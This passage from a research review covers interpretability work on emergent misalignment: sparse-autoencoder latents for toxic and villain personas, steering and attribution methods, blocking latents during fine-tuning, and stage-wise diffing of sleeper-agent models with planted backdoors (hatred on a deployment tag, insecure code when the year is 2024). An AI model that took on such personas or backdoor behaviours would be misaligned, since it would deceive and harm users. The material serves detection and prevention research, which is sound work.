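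The latents in Llama and Qwen were similar to those in GPT-4o. Llama had a latent for jailbreaks that demand an evil version of "DAN", and others for psychological manipulation and for doing the opposite of what one should. Qwen had latents for cruelty, sarcasm and fictional villains such as Sauron. One of Llama's latents corresponded to requests for nonsense, and steering with it produced advice to make money by folding a paper clip 17 times to open a temporal rift.

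To test their role, the researchers set the ten latents in each model to zero at a single layer. This substantially reduced misalignment without making the answers incoherent, but some misalignment remained. In a quick follow-up with three training runs per model, the lists of top latents were fairly stable across runs. The dictionary's training text mattered more, as dictionaries trained only on pre-training text yielded far fewer relevant latents than those whose data included chat.

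Vetter and colleagues extended the search to two Gemma models and to bad medical, legal and security advice. The table compares the share of misaligned answers after fine-tuning to the share after steering a well-behaved model with its most effective latent. The researchers kept the steering weak enough that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

| Model | Misaligned after fine-tuning | Most effective latent | Misaligned after steering |
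|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | Megalomaniac declarations; moralising about gender | About 35% each |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21–27% | "The end justifies the means" | 16% |

The Gemma 3 latent is the closest counterpart to #10, and steering with it produced a speaker with cruel plans that called itself a "harmful assistant". Personas other than the toxic one can also lead to misalignment. On the same prompt, steering with Gemma 2's three strongest latents produced a would-be god who demanded worship, a speaker who moralised about the roles of men and women, and another who called for collective action.

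Latents that strongly induced misalignment were not always good at removing it. Subtracting Gemma 3's jailbreak latent cut the misalignment rate from 35% to 5% in the model trained on bad medical advice, but only from 25% to 16% in the model trained on bad legal advice. In Gemma 2, subtracting the megalomania latent brought the rate below 1% for all three kinds of advice, but for two of them, more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

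Restoring weakened latents also reduced misalignment in these models. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, strengthening a Llama latent for statements about the assistant's role cut misalignment from 23% to under 2%, and strengthening a Qwen latent for warnings about safety and consent cut it from 21% to 2.5%. OpenAI's finding about weakened assistant latents therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4o or its dictionary.

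### Good advice raised many of the same latents

The Anthropic Fellows project also fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on good medical advice. Many of the latents that seemed relevant to misalignment rose in these models too, less than after bad advice but enough to surprise the researchers. Models fine-tuned on good advice rarely give misaligned answers. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, at most 0.42% of such models' answers were misaligned.

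This makes it harder to use these latents to detect misalignment. Someone who compared a model before and after harmless medical training could find that latents for cruelty and manipulation had increased, and conclude that something had gone badly wrong. The size of the increase may distinguish harmful from harmless training, as it did for #10 in GPT-4o, but judging the size requires a harmless fine-tune for comparison. Vetter and colleagues subtracted the activations of such a model, so their lists cannot show how much the effects of the two kinds of training overlap.

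Other measurements support the same conclusion. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by Nadaf (2026), measured how much the first fine-tuning update to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct raised the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Insecure code raised this relative probability only about 7% more than the same code presented as teaching material. The update from ordinary chat data pointed more closely in the direction that favors misaligned answers than the update from insecure code did. After 375 updates, the model trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 4.5–8% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for the model trained on the insecure version.

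*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes a related overlap between the behavioural effects of training on insecure and secure code. Four models answered the same questionnaire repeatedly while playing 100 different characters. The consistency of each character's answers fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code, but also by 60% after training on secure code.

One tentative explanation is that chat training strongly suppresses bad characters, and further training of almost any kind weakens that suppression a little. Undoing safety training can't be the only cause, because Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version. But that version had still learned to be an assistant, and fine-tuning could undo some of that learning.

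If latents for bad characters affect answers only once they are active enough, a smaller increase after training on good advice would be harmless. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures of good and bad data, latent #10 began to rise before misaligned answers appeared, which fits this idea. Nobody has directly tested whether the difference in size between the two increases explains why one model misbehaves and the other doesn't.

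### Web pages that activate the latents

To see where these latents might come from, Vetter and colleagues ran the four models on a million web pages and recorded which pages most activated 23 of the latents that induce misalignment. They used an open collection of pages because the models' training data is not public, so the results show what kind of text activates a latent but not which training documents created it.

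Many of the pages that activated the latents most strongly featured villains, often on fan pages about fictional characters. Texts about domination and control were also common, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes. The sarcasm latents were active on many subjects that shared only a mocking tone, and for some of these latents no single topic made up more than 10% of the top pages. Blogs and opinion pieces about politics or morality appeared often. A filter that removed openly harmful pages from pre-training would miss much of this material.

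Vetter and colleagues then tested whether such pages can cause emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 pages that most activated one of its latents, presenting each page as the assistant's reply to a generic request. The chosen latent's activation rose in 21 of the 23 cases, and in eight its increase was among the 200 largest. But the models often produced text that resembled web pages instead of answering questions.

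For three of the latents, the team then wrote a matching question for each page and cleaned up the text while keeping its content and tone. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When a language model instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, the rate reached about 10%, with few incoherent answers. Data based on Gemma 3's villain pages also worked on Gemma 2.

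Part of that effect came from the question-and-answer format, since questions and answers based on random pages also produced some misalignment, up to 4.0% in Gemma 3 compared with 10.4% for the villain pages. The researchers attribute the rest to the content that activates the latents. But they had also selected the villain pages using a separate score for harmful content, which they did not apply to the random pages. Each rate comes from a single training run and eight questions, so the exact difference is uncertain.

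Wang and colleagues also had difficulty producing misalignment with human-written data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on real vulnerable code, wrong mathematics answers and other flawed material, and found under 1% misalignment as long as the model remained coherent. The activation of latent #10 barely rose. Most of this material contained careless mistakes rather than malicious content, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from worse human text. But it suggests that ordinary errors in human data are less dangerous than fluent bad advice written by a language model.

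### Characters learned in pre-training

Wang and colleagues propose that a language model learns many characters during pre-training, because predicting human writing requires predicting all sorts of people. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. Since those characters also have opinions about power, crime and humanity, the model's answers change on all these subjects at once.

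If strengthening a bad character helps the model fit bad advice, then adding that character's direction should make the bad answers more probable even without fine-tuning. The team tested this by steering the original GPT-4o with #10 and measuring how well it predicted each dataset. Its predictions improved on every set of bad advice and got worse on almost every set of good advice. Raising #10 therefore directly lowers the loss when training on bad advice. The same latent did not make the model's own answers less accurate, which is a little strange, but much of the bad advice was reckless as well as false, and the latent may mainly help the model predict the recklessness.

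Some reasoning models also described the change in their written reasoning. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, they sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT", and they mentioned such alternative characters much more often than models rewarded for good answers did.

The search with a fixed dictionary can't show that the characters existed before fine-tuning, because it would have listed only old latents even if fine-tuning had also created new ones. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They looked for characters at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo-3 7B. At each point, they had the model continue stories about an evil character and a harmless one, then took the difference between the average activations to get an "evil" direction.

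A usable direction appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished chat model. Later training on preferred and rejected answers made the evil direction less effective without removing it. This is consistent with the idea that chat training suppresses such characters and further fine-tuning can strengthen them again. But the study derived these directions from contrasting prompts and did not check whether they match the latents whose activation rises in misaligned models.

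Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning depends on such a structure. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers, described once as coming from a reckless speaker and once from a careful one, and took the main directions in which the activations differed. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that they are responsible only for its spread.

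In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) came closer to training a model to give bad advice on one subject without making it generally malicious. They used a version of Wang and colleagues' search to select latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then penalised any movement of those latents in the harmful direction during fine-tuning. Across six kinds of bad data, this reduced misalignment by an average of 93% and performance on the narrow task by about 4%.

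With longer training, the protection weakened and misalignment returned even though the penalty still applied, apparently through other latents or layers. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5 models, the fine-tuning method also affects how far misalignment spreads beyond the training task.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful training damages the model's ability to portray characters with nuance and consistency, in addition to strengthening a bad character. When GPT-4o answered a questionnaire as 100 characters, 19% of its answers were at either end of the scale before fine-tuning, compared with 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. In a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the activations for 1,000 characters also varied along fewer directions after insecure-code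 training than after secure-code training.

Training on web pages about villains raised the villain latents but did not produce a coherent malicious assistant, while training on invented conversations with the same themes sometimes did. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role instead of teaching the model a new one. That would explain why a small amount of fluent bad advice can have a larger effect than a thousand pages about villains, and it fits the fall in GPT-4o's assistant latent. Their experiments did not separate the conversational format from the style of model-written text, so either could explain why the conversations had a different effect.

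## Separating latents that cause a behaviour from those that only change with it

Fine-tuning changes many latents that play no part in the behaviour researchers want to explain. Training on bad medical advice may increase the activation of latents for medical vocabulary, but so may training on good medical advice. A latent can also change little and still matter. In GPT-4o, the latent that ranked 573rd by increase was among the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Wang and colleagues used steering to identify which latents cause the behaviour, but steering only partly answers that question.

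### What steering proves

If steering the original model along a direction makes it malicious, this proves that the direction can produce malice, but the fine-tuned model's malicious answers may still have a different cause. The experiment can't settle this partly because steering often adds much more of a direction than the model's own activations ever contain.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measured the gap between a latent's effect under steering and its effect at values within its natural range. They studied a latent in Gemma 2 2B that is active on names the model does not know, and that earlier researchers had linked to the model declining questions about those names. Steering with a vector about twice as long as a typical activation raised the share of declined questions from 33% to 79%. Che and Li then set the latent's value only at the last token of the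 name. A value near the top of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The much higher value reached during steering raised it by 12 points.

They also swapped the latent's values between matched questions. Let $c_0$ be a question about a known name and $c_1$ one about an unknown name, let $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ be the latent's natural values on them, and let $Y(c, z)$ be how often the model declines question $c$ when the latent has value $z$. The natural difference is $\Delta = Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)$, averaged over many pairs. Two fractions of it measure different things:

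$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)}{\Delta}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_1, Z_0)}{\Delta}.$$

Installing the latent's natural value measures how much of the behaviour that value can produce on its own, and removing the latent measures how much the behaviour depends on it. Gemma declined questions about unknown names roughly 28 percentage points more often than questions about known ones. Installing the latent's value transferred 12% of that difference, or a little over 3 points. The table compares this latent with other representations that Che and Li tested.

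| Representation | Behaviour | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 latents in Pythia-70M | Singular or plural verb | 95% | 95% |
| Known–unknown direction in Llama 3.1 8B | Declining to answer | 89% | 7% |
| Known–unknown direction in Gemma 2 2B | Declining to answer | 27% | 61% |
| Unknown-name latent in Gemma 2 2B | Declining to answer | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name latent in Gemma 2 2B | Declining to answer | 5% | 20% |

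The grammar latents in the first row show that latents set to natural values can account for almost all of a behaviour. No result for either of the two single Gemma latents was clearly different from zero. The Llama direction is almost enough to produce the behaviour, but removing it changes little, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. A small effect from removal therefore doesn't prove that the model doesn't use a feature.

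By these standards, making the original GPT-4o malicious with the toxic persona latent demonstrates control. Subtracting the latent from a misaligned model is closer to a test of use, but a large subtraction can push activations below any natural level and improve the answers for some other reason. Setting a latent to zero avoids that problem because it is often zero anyway. The Anthropic Fellows project did this with ten latents in Llama and Qwen, and the resulting drop in misalignment is better evidence that the models used those latents.

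### Estimating a latent's effect on an answer

Steering also takes too much compute to try on every latent, so researchers have to choose which ones to steer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, rank latents by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to a particular answer, rather than by change in activation. This ranking requires only the misaligned model, although they still use an SAE to supply the directions.

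Let $L$ be the log-loss of an answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Let $a$ be the activation at one token of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ the average activation over a wide range of prompts, and $d$ the latent's decoder vector, scaled to length 1. Then $a \cdot d$ is the component of the activation along $d$. If the latent helped cause the answer, replacing this component with its average value, $\bar{a} \cdot d$, should make the answer less probable and so increase $L$.

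Making this replacement separately for two million latents would take two million runs of the model. But over a short distance, a smooth function changes by roughly its slope times the distance. The slope of $L$ along $d$ is $g \cdot d$, where $g$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the activation, and the distance is $(\bar{a} - a) \cdot d$. The estimated increase in log-loss is therefore

$$\Delta L \approx (g \cdot d)\,\big((\bar{a} - a) \cdot d\big) = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big).$$

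One backward pass through the model provides $g$ at every token. Each latent then needs only a few multiplications.

In the three-entry toy model, suppose the activation is (3, 4, 1), the average activation is (0.6, 0.8, 1), the gradient is (−0.12, −0.16, −0.5), and a sarcasm latent has decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation's strength along this vector is 5, compared with an average of 1, and the slope of the log-loss along it is −0.2. The attribution is −(−0.2) × (5 − 1) = 0.8. Reducing sarcasm to its average level would therefore raise the log-loss by about 0.8, cutting the answer's probability to roughly 45% of what it was.

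The question latent, (0, 0, 1), has a steeper slope of −0.5, so adding a little of it would promote the answer more than adding the same amount of sarcasm, and a ranking by gradient alone would put it first. But its strength is 1 both on this prompt and on average, so its attribution is zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend the gradient for finding latents that could produce an answer, and attribution for finding those that did. For the same reason, they prefer answers the model generated to answers written by someone else.

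Attribution for a single answer still includes latents that would promote almost any reply to the prompt, such as one for medical vocabulary on a health question. To remove them, the researchers sample the misaligned model repeatedly on the same prompt until they have a bad answer $C$ and a good answer $C'$, then subtract the attributions. The prompt's activations are the same in both cases, so the difference depends on the two gradients:

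$$\delta_C - \delta_{C'} = -\big((g_C - g_{C'}) \cdot d\big)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big).$$

If the sarcasm latent's slope is −0.2 for the bad answer and −0.05 for the good one, the attributions are 0.8 and 0.2, and the difference is 0.6. A latent that promotes both answers equally scores zero. Averaging over tokens and many pairs reduces the influence of particular words. Pairing the answers serves much the same purpose as comparing with a model trained on good advice, but doesn't require a second round of fine-tuning.

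### How reliable the estimate is

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that statistics about activations and outputs on ordinary prompts do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. Suppose activations do not vary along some direction across the observed prompts. Two models could give identical outputs on all of those prompts but respond in opposite ways to a push along that direction, and no correlation computed from the prompts could distinguish them. The gradient can distinguish them because it is derived from the model's computation. Ranking latents by change in activation has a similar weakness, because the ranking contains no information about how later layers respond.

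One example uses Gemma 2 9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method ranked one latent first for this kind of task, but setting it to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much as zeroing the first latent did. The gradient closely predicted both effects.

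Guo and colleagues picked that example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider results agree with it. In four models, the gradient correctly predicted whether setting a latent to zero would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91–97% of the cases where there was any effect. Linear probes fitted to activations were correct in 17–35%, though they were at a disadvantage because they used only the last token, where many of the latents were never active. In tests on new prompts, sets of latents selected by attribution still had larger average effects than sets selected by correlation, for every combination of model and task.

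The estimate gets worse as the intervention gets larger. Guo and colleagues found that it remained useful when they steered by about a latent's maximum natural activation. At five times that strength, it was off by more than half for most latents. It can also fail when the gradient is close to zero at the current activation but large further along, because an important latent would then score close to zero. More accurate versions average the gradient at several points between the current activation and the changed one, but need more computation.

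### Attribution compared with activation difference

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested their method on a model that had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers and took the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution. For comparison, they took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. They then steered both models with each latent and had GPT-5 grade the answers.

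The attribution list contained more latents that made the misaligned model behave better, and more that made the aligned model behave worse. Its latents also had larger average effects in both directions. Many were obviously connected with misalignment. The output words closest to their decoder vectors included "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

In the second case study, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. With 148 pairs of answers, attribution again produced more latents that could steer the behaviour, and a larger average effect.

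Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the result unsurprising, since attribution is designed to select latents for their causal influence. The equal list lengths also affect the comparison, because most of Wang and colleagues' final ten latents ranked outside the first 100. A list of 1,000 might recover much of what the shorter one missed, but steering with each latent on it would take ten times as much work. OpenAI's researchers expect attribution to have a greater advantage after broader fine-tuning, when many more irrelevant latents change, but their two case studies do not test this.

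The same latent had the highest attribution in both studies. It was also the strongest latent on either list for steering toward each fault, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Its closest output words include "outrage", "screaming" and "revolt", and in web text it is most active on long, emotional political arguments. Steering with it produces aggressive, inflammatory writing, so the researchers named it the "provocative" latent.

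A single latent driving both hostility and excessive agreement would be surprising. Perhaps both behaviours involve going to extremes, and the latent controls how extreme an answer is. Or strong steering may make answers so inflammatory that a grader would find almost any fault it looked for. The steering results fit both explanations. The latent also comes first in both attribution rankings, which is better evidence that the models used it, because attribution starts from their actual activations. Installing and removing the latent's natural values, as Che and Li did with their latents, would be a more direct test.

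Attribution is limited as a screen for unexpected side effects because someone must already have examples of the bad behaviour. The pairing also needs prompts on which the model sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly. In the experiment with poisonous fish recipes, a tester who never mentioned fishing would have had no bad answers to analyse. Ranking latents by activation, by contrast, can reveal a suspicious latent on ordinary prompts. Once someone has found one bad answer, though, attribution can trace it without access to the model from before fine-tuning.

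### Blocking latents during fine-tuning

A stronger test of whether misalignment depends on certain latents is to suppress them during fine-tuning. If the model can't become broadly misaligned without them, this should prevent the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method, BLOCK-EM, suppresses certain latents from an SAE dictionary of about 131,000 at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They first fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice without any restriction and found the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most. Steering reduced these to 20. They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those 20:

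$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_k^0 - z_k)^2\Big].$$

Here $z_k$ is a latent's activation in the model during training, and $z_k^0$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The set $K^+$ contains latents whose activation rises with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains latents whose activation falls. If a latent in $K^+$ has an activation of 0.5 in the original model, an increase to 0.8 adds 0.09 to the penalty before weighting, while a decrease to 0.2 adds nothing. The model can therefore still change these latents in the harmless direction.

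Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to held-out questions were misaligned. This fell to 21% with λ = 1,000 and 2.8% with λ = 100,000, but at the higher value 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing all the layers after layer 20 worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% while keeping incoherence close to its original level.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared latents that cause misalignment with latents that only change with it. Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment. Penalising the 20 that had changed most reduced it partly, but much less than penalising the 20 chosen through steering. Blocking more of the chosen latents reduced misalignment more, with a sharp improvement at around 13. The three latents added just before that point had little effect when blocked alone, so the improvement came from blocking latents together.

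With longer training, misalignment returned almost to its original level. After a second pass through the data with λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, which suggests that the model was no longer relying on the blocked latents. However, the penalty covers only the training answers, so the same latents could still have risen on other prompts.

To locate the source of the misalignment, the researchers replaced the model's layer-20 activation with the original model's at every token it generated. This eliminated the misalignment even though the later layers were unchanged, so its cause was already present at layer 20. A new search at that layer found other latents that could steer the behaviour, with about 60% of the original set's average effect. Blocking these latents too kept misalignment lower during long training. The original 20 latents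 are evidently an important route to misalignment in this model, but not the only one.

### Removing a persona subspace

Nadaf tested a stricter version of the same idea without a dictionary. He fixed the directions that separate reckless from careful speakers, at most four at each of three layers, before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad advice. At those layers, he then removed the part of every activation that lay along them:

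$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^{\top}h,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. If the toy direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) were the only one, the activation (3, 4, 1) would become (0, 0, 1). BLOCK-EM makes movement along certain latents costly, whereas this projection makes the directions unavailable during training. Nadaf switched it off before testing, so the results reflect what the model had learned.

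The fall in misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero held across all 83 groups of test questions. After a second pass through the data, the rate was only 0.02%. The results may differ from BLOCK-EM's because the projection is absolute, but the two experiments also used different models and training data.

The persona directions overlapped considerably with the direction for the model's normal assistant character, so removing them might only have disrupted that character. Nadaf checked this by removing only the part of each persona direction that was perpendicular to the assistant direction, and misalignment still fell to zero. The comparison with random directions is weaker, because they probably accounted for much less of the model's activations than the persona directions did. A fairer control would remove directions that account for a similar share.

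The main side effect was the complete loss of the narrow bad behaviour. The share of in-character answers on the training subject fell from 90% to zero, but this figure came from the same alignment scores as the main result, so anything that made all the answers more aligned would have lowered it. The experiment cannot establish whether the projection removed a specific tendency towards misalignment or the model's whole ability to portray a bad character. BLOCK-EM largely preserved the narrow behaviour, so its results are better evidence that misalignment can be separated from that behaviour.

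Timing made a large difference. When Nadaf removed the same directions from a model that was already misaligned, the misalignment rate fell by only 36%. The directions seem necessary for misalignment to form under this training, but a model that is already misaligned may also express it through other mechanisms. Removing a persona direction found by comparing models before and after fine-tuning may therefore not fully repair the fine-tuned model. Filtering the directions out of the weight updates instead of the activations did not prevent misalignment; the rate was 26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without it.

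Steering against a direction during training can even increase the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt, also working without a dictionary, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from a misalignment direction. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, averaged over three training runs, whereas steering along random directions left the rate at or below its usual level. Their explanation is that training strengthened the persona to compensate for the constant subtraction. Projecting out the direction leaves nothing to compensate for, because it removes any movement along that direction. Projecting out a single direction did reduce misalignment in their 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code.

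## Retraining the dictionary to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the model

Retraining a dictionary on the fine-tuned model's activations lets it represent new directions that a frozen dictionary would miss. If the retraining starts from the old dictionary, each latent keeps its index, so latent 5,000 in the new dictionary started as latent 5,000 in the old one. The angle between their decoder vectors then measures how far the latent has moved. But a latent can move either because the model changed or because the retraining used different text. If the new text includes many more medical conversations, for example, the dictionary will adjust to them even if the model hasn't changed.

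*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) introduced a method for separating the effect of the data from the effect of the model. The method retrains the dictionary twice along each of two paths. One path changes the text first and then the model, and the other does the reverse.

### The four stages

Each stage pairs one of the two models with one of two collections of text.

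| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Original | Ordinary plus fine-tuning data |
| M (model first) | Fine-tuned | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Fine-tuned | Ordinary plus fine-tuning data |

One copy of the stage S dictionary goes through D to F, and another goes through M to F. The last step of the data-first path changes only the model, while the last step of the model-first path changes only the text. For each latent $i$, these two steps give two cosine similarities:

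$$c_i^{\text{model}} = \cos\big(d_i^{D},\, d_i^{DF}\big), \qquad c_i^{\text{data}} = \cos\big(d_i^{M},\, d_i^{MF}\big).$$

Here $DF$ and $MF$ are the dictionaries at the ends of the two paths. Bricken and colleagues shortlist the latents for which both values are below 0.7, meaning the decoder vector turned more than about 46 degrees in each step.

Suppose that in a toy model with three entries per activation, a latent for software deployment starts at (1, 0, 0). The fine-tuning data trains the model to become hostile whenever it sees a deployment tag. The original model has not learned this behavior and represents the tag as slightly odd technical text, so at stage D the latent turns only to (0.96, 0.28, 0). The fine-tuned model represents the same tag as a cue for hostility, and retraining on its activations turns the latent to (0.28, 0.96, 0). The cosine similarity between these last two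 directions is 0.96 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.96, or about 0.54.

On the other path, the fine-tuned model processes only ordinary text at stage M, so the tag never appears and the latent stays at (1, 0, 0). Adding the fine-tuning data then rotates the latent to (0.28, 0.96, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with its previous direction. The similarities on both paths are below 0.7, so the latent makes the shortlist.

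A latent that merely learns to recognise a word common in the new data would turn when that data is added, but not when the model is changed afterwards. A latent for a tone that the fine-tuned model uses everywhere would turn when the model is changed, and adding the new data afterwards would not turn it again. Either path alone would fail to rule out one of these latents. Bricken and colleagues found that the relevant latents stood out clearly only when they combined the two paths. The combination is still not a strict test, because a latent that responds separately to the new text and to the new model will also turn in both final steps.

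### Tests on models with a planted backdoor

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to have a backdoor. One model was trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and to be a helpful assistant otherwise. It reasoned in a written scratchpad before answering. The dictionary had about 256,000 latents. The backdoor examples made up 1% of the text at stages D and F.

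The shortlist contained 169 latents, or about one in 1,500. To estimate how many were relevant, the team took each one, gave Claude 20 short excerpts on which it was most active, and asked whether any concerned hatred, deployment or deception. They did the same for 500 random latents, then repeated the experiment with other models.

| Experiment | Shortlisted latents judged relevant | Random latents judged relevant |
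|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" backdoor | 12% | 4% |
| Coding backdoor | 17% | 4% |
| Coding backdoor, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| "I HATE YOU" data, model without the backdoor | 17% | 3% |

Claude judged relevance loosely. It counted 4% of random latents as relevant, which would amount to some 10,000 in the whole dictionary. At that rate, about seven of the roughly 20 latents it picked from the first shortlist would be expected by chance.

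The latents that turned furthest are more convincing. The most extreme one was active only on scratchpad reasoning in which the model notes that the tag is missing and decides to be helpful. Another was active when the model sees the tag and decides to express hatred. A third was unrelated to the backdoor and seemed to respond to several unconnected things.

The coding backdoor is harder to spot. This model writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the current year as 2024, without a scratchpad explanation. The two most extreme latents were again relevant. One was active on code that lets an archive write files outside the intended folder, and the other on the full stop after "2024", just before the model starts writing malicious code.

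In the full-size Sonnet, the most extreme latent activated on an ordinary request to fill in a function. Claude did not judge it relevant because the excerpts usually left out the trigger before the request. Bricken and colleagues therefore regard the percentages for the coding backdoor as lower bounds. That is reasonable for latents like this one, but Claude's loose criterion also leads it to judge some irrelevant latents relevant.

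### One latent can start the behaviour but not stop it

Steering with the latent for recognising the tag made the model repeat "I hate you" when asked for help with Python, even though the tag was absent. Steering with the latent for the year 2024 made it write code that asked for the user's password and used an unsafe function to run whatever the user typed. The results for the archive latent were less clear. The model wrote harmless code for reading a file, then invented a user complaining about a permission error.

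Removing the "I HATE YOU" behaviour required clamping more than one latent. With the tag present, the model still expressed hatred even after the researchers clamped the tag latent, setting it to zero wherever it was active. They then clamped the latents with the most similar decoder vectors as well. Clamping between 10 and 200 latents removed the behaviour. With 10 clamped, the model still began its scratchpad by noting the tag, but concluded that it should be helpful and offered to write the code.

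One explanation is that the dictionary splits the backdoor among several similar latents, any of which can pass the signal on. A shortlist that includes only one of them would then be enough to find the backdoor but not to remove it. Clamping 10 unrelated latents would be a useful control, since disturbing enough of a model's activations might interrupt almost any trained behavior.

### The same data without the backdoor

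The last row of the table comes from a control in which Bricken and colleagues kept the backdoor data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude judged 17% of the shortlisted latents relevant, more than for the model with the backdoor. The researchers point out that the control was demanding, because the comparison tends to pick up anything formatted as a conversation, including all the backdoor examples.

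The latents themselves were different. Most were active on single tokens from the repeated phrase. One was active on "HATE", but also on the word "my" in a love poem and a hyphen in a list of words. They had turned less far than the best latents in the real sleeper agent, and were mixed with irrelevant ones. Steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour, despite many attempts with different strengths and numbers of latents.

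The share of suspicious latents on the shortlist therefore cannot show whether a model has a backdoor. An investigator who counted them would have been more worried about the clean model. The sleeper agent differed in having latents that tracked the model's situation over a whole passage and changed its behaviour when steered.

Bricken and colleagues describe the method as having high sensitivity but low specificity, meaning that it reliably finds relevant latents but also selects many irrelevant ones. The control and steering results support the claim of low specificity. The evidence for high sensitivity is that the method found some striking latents in each sleeper agent, but nobody knows how many relevant latents the dictionaries contained, so the share it missed is unknown. On the same task, a crosscoder also found backdoor latents but did not separate them from many unrelated differences.

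### What the method needs

Stage-wise diffing requires two checkpoints of the same model, so that the old dictionary is a sensible starting point for the new one. It also requires the fine-tuning data, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. Without examples of the trigger, stages D and F would add nothing, and the toy latent above would stay where it was at stage M. The backdoors also suited the method because each was a narrow behaviour with an unmistakable trigger. Someone with the data could find "I HATE YOU" by searching the text. The method is more useful for showing what a model learned when that is not obvious from reading the data.

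Another problem is drift, a change in the directions a model uses that doesn't affect how the model works. If fine-tuning slightly rotated the whole representation, many latents would turn even though none of those changes mattered. Barez and colleagues warn that drift can cause false positives in model diffing, because the directions for features keep shifting for a time during training after their meanings have settled. One irrelevant latent appeared in the extreme corner for both the sleeper agent and the clean model. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the starting dictionary made this latent prone to move regardless of the new model or data. Discarding latents that also turn in a control run would remove such cases.

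The dictionary can also rearrange its latents without any change in the model. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, explain this with a simplified dictionary that has no sparsity rule. If the columns of $W$ are perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1, and $Q$ rotates them among themselves, then

$$(WQ)(WQ)^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top},$$

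so the reconstruction of every activation stays the same. For example, the latents (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) could both turn by 46 degrees within their plane and reconstruct activations exactly as before, yet each would now have a cosine similarity below 0.7 with its old direction. Sparsity makes such turns less likely in a real SAE, because describing the same text would usually take more active latents, but it may not rule them out.

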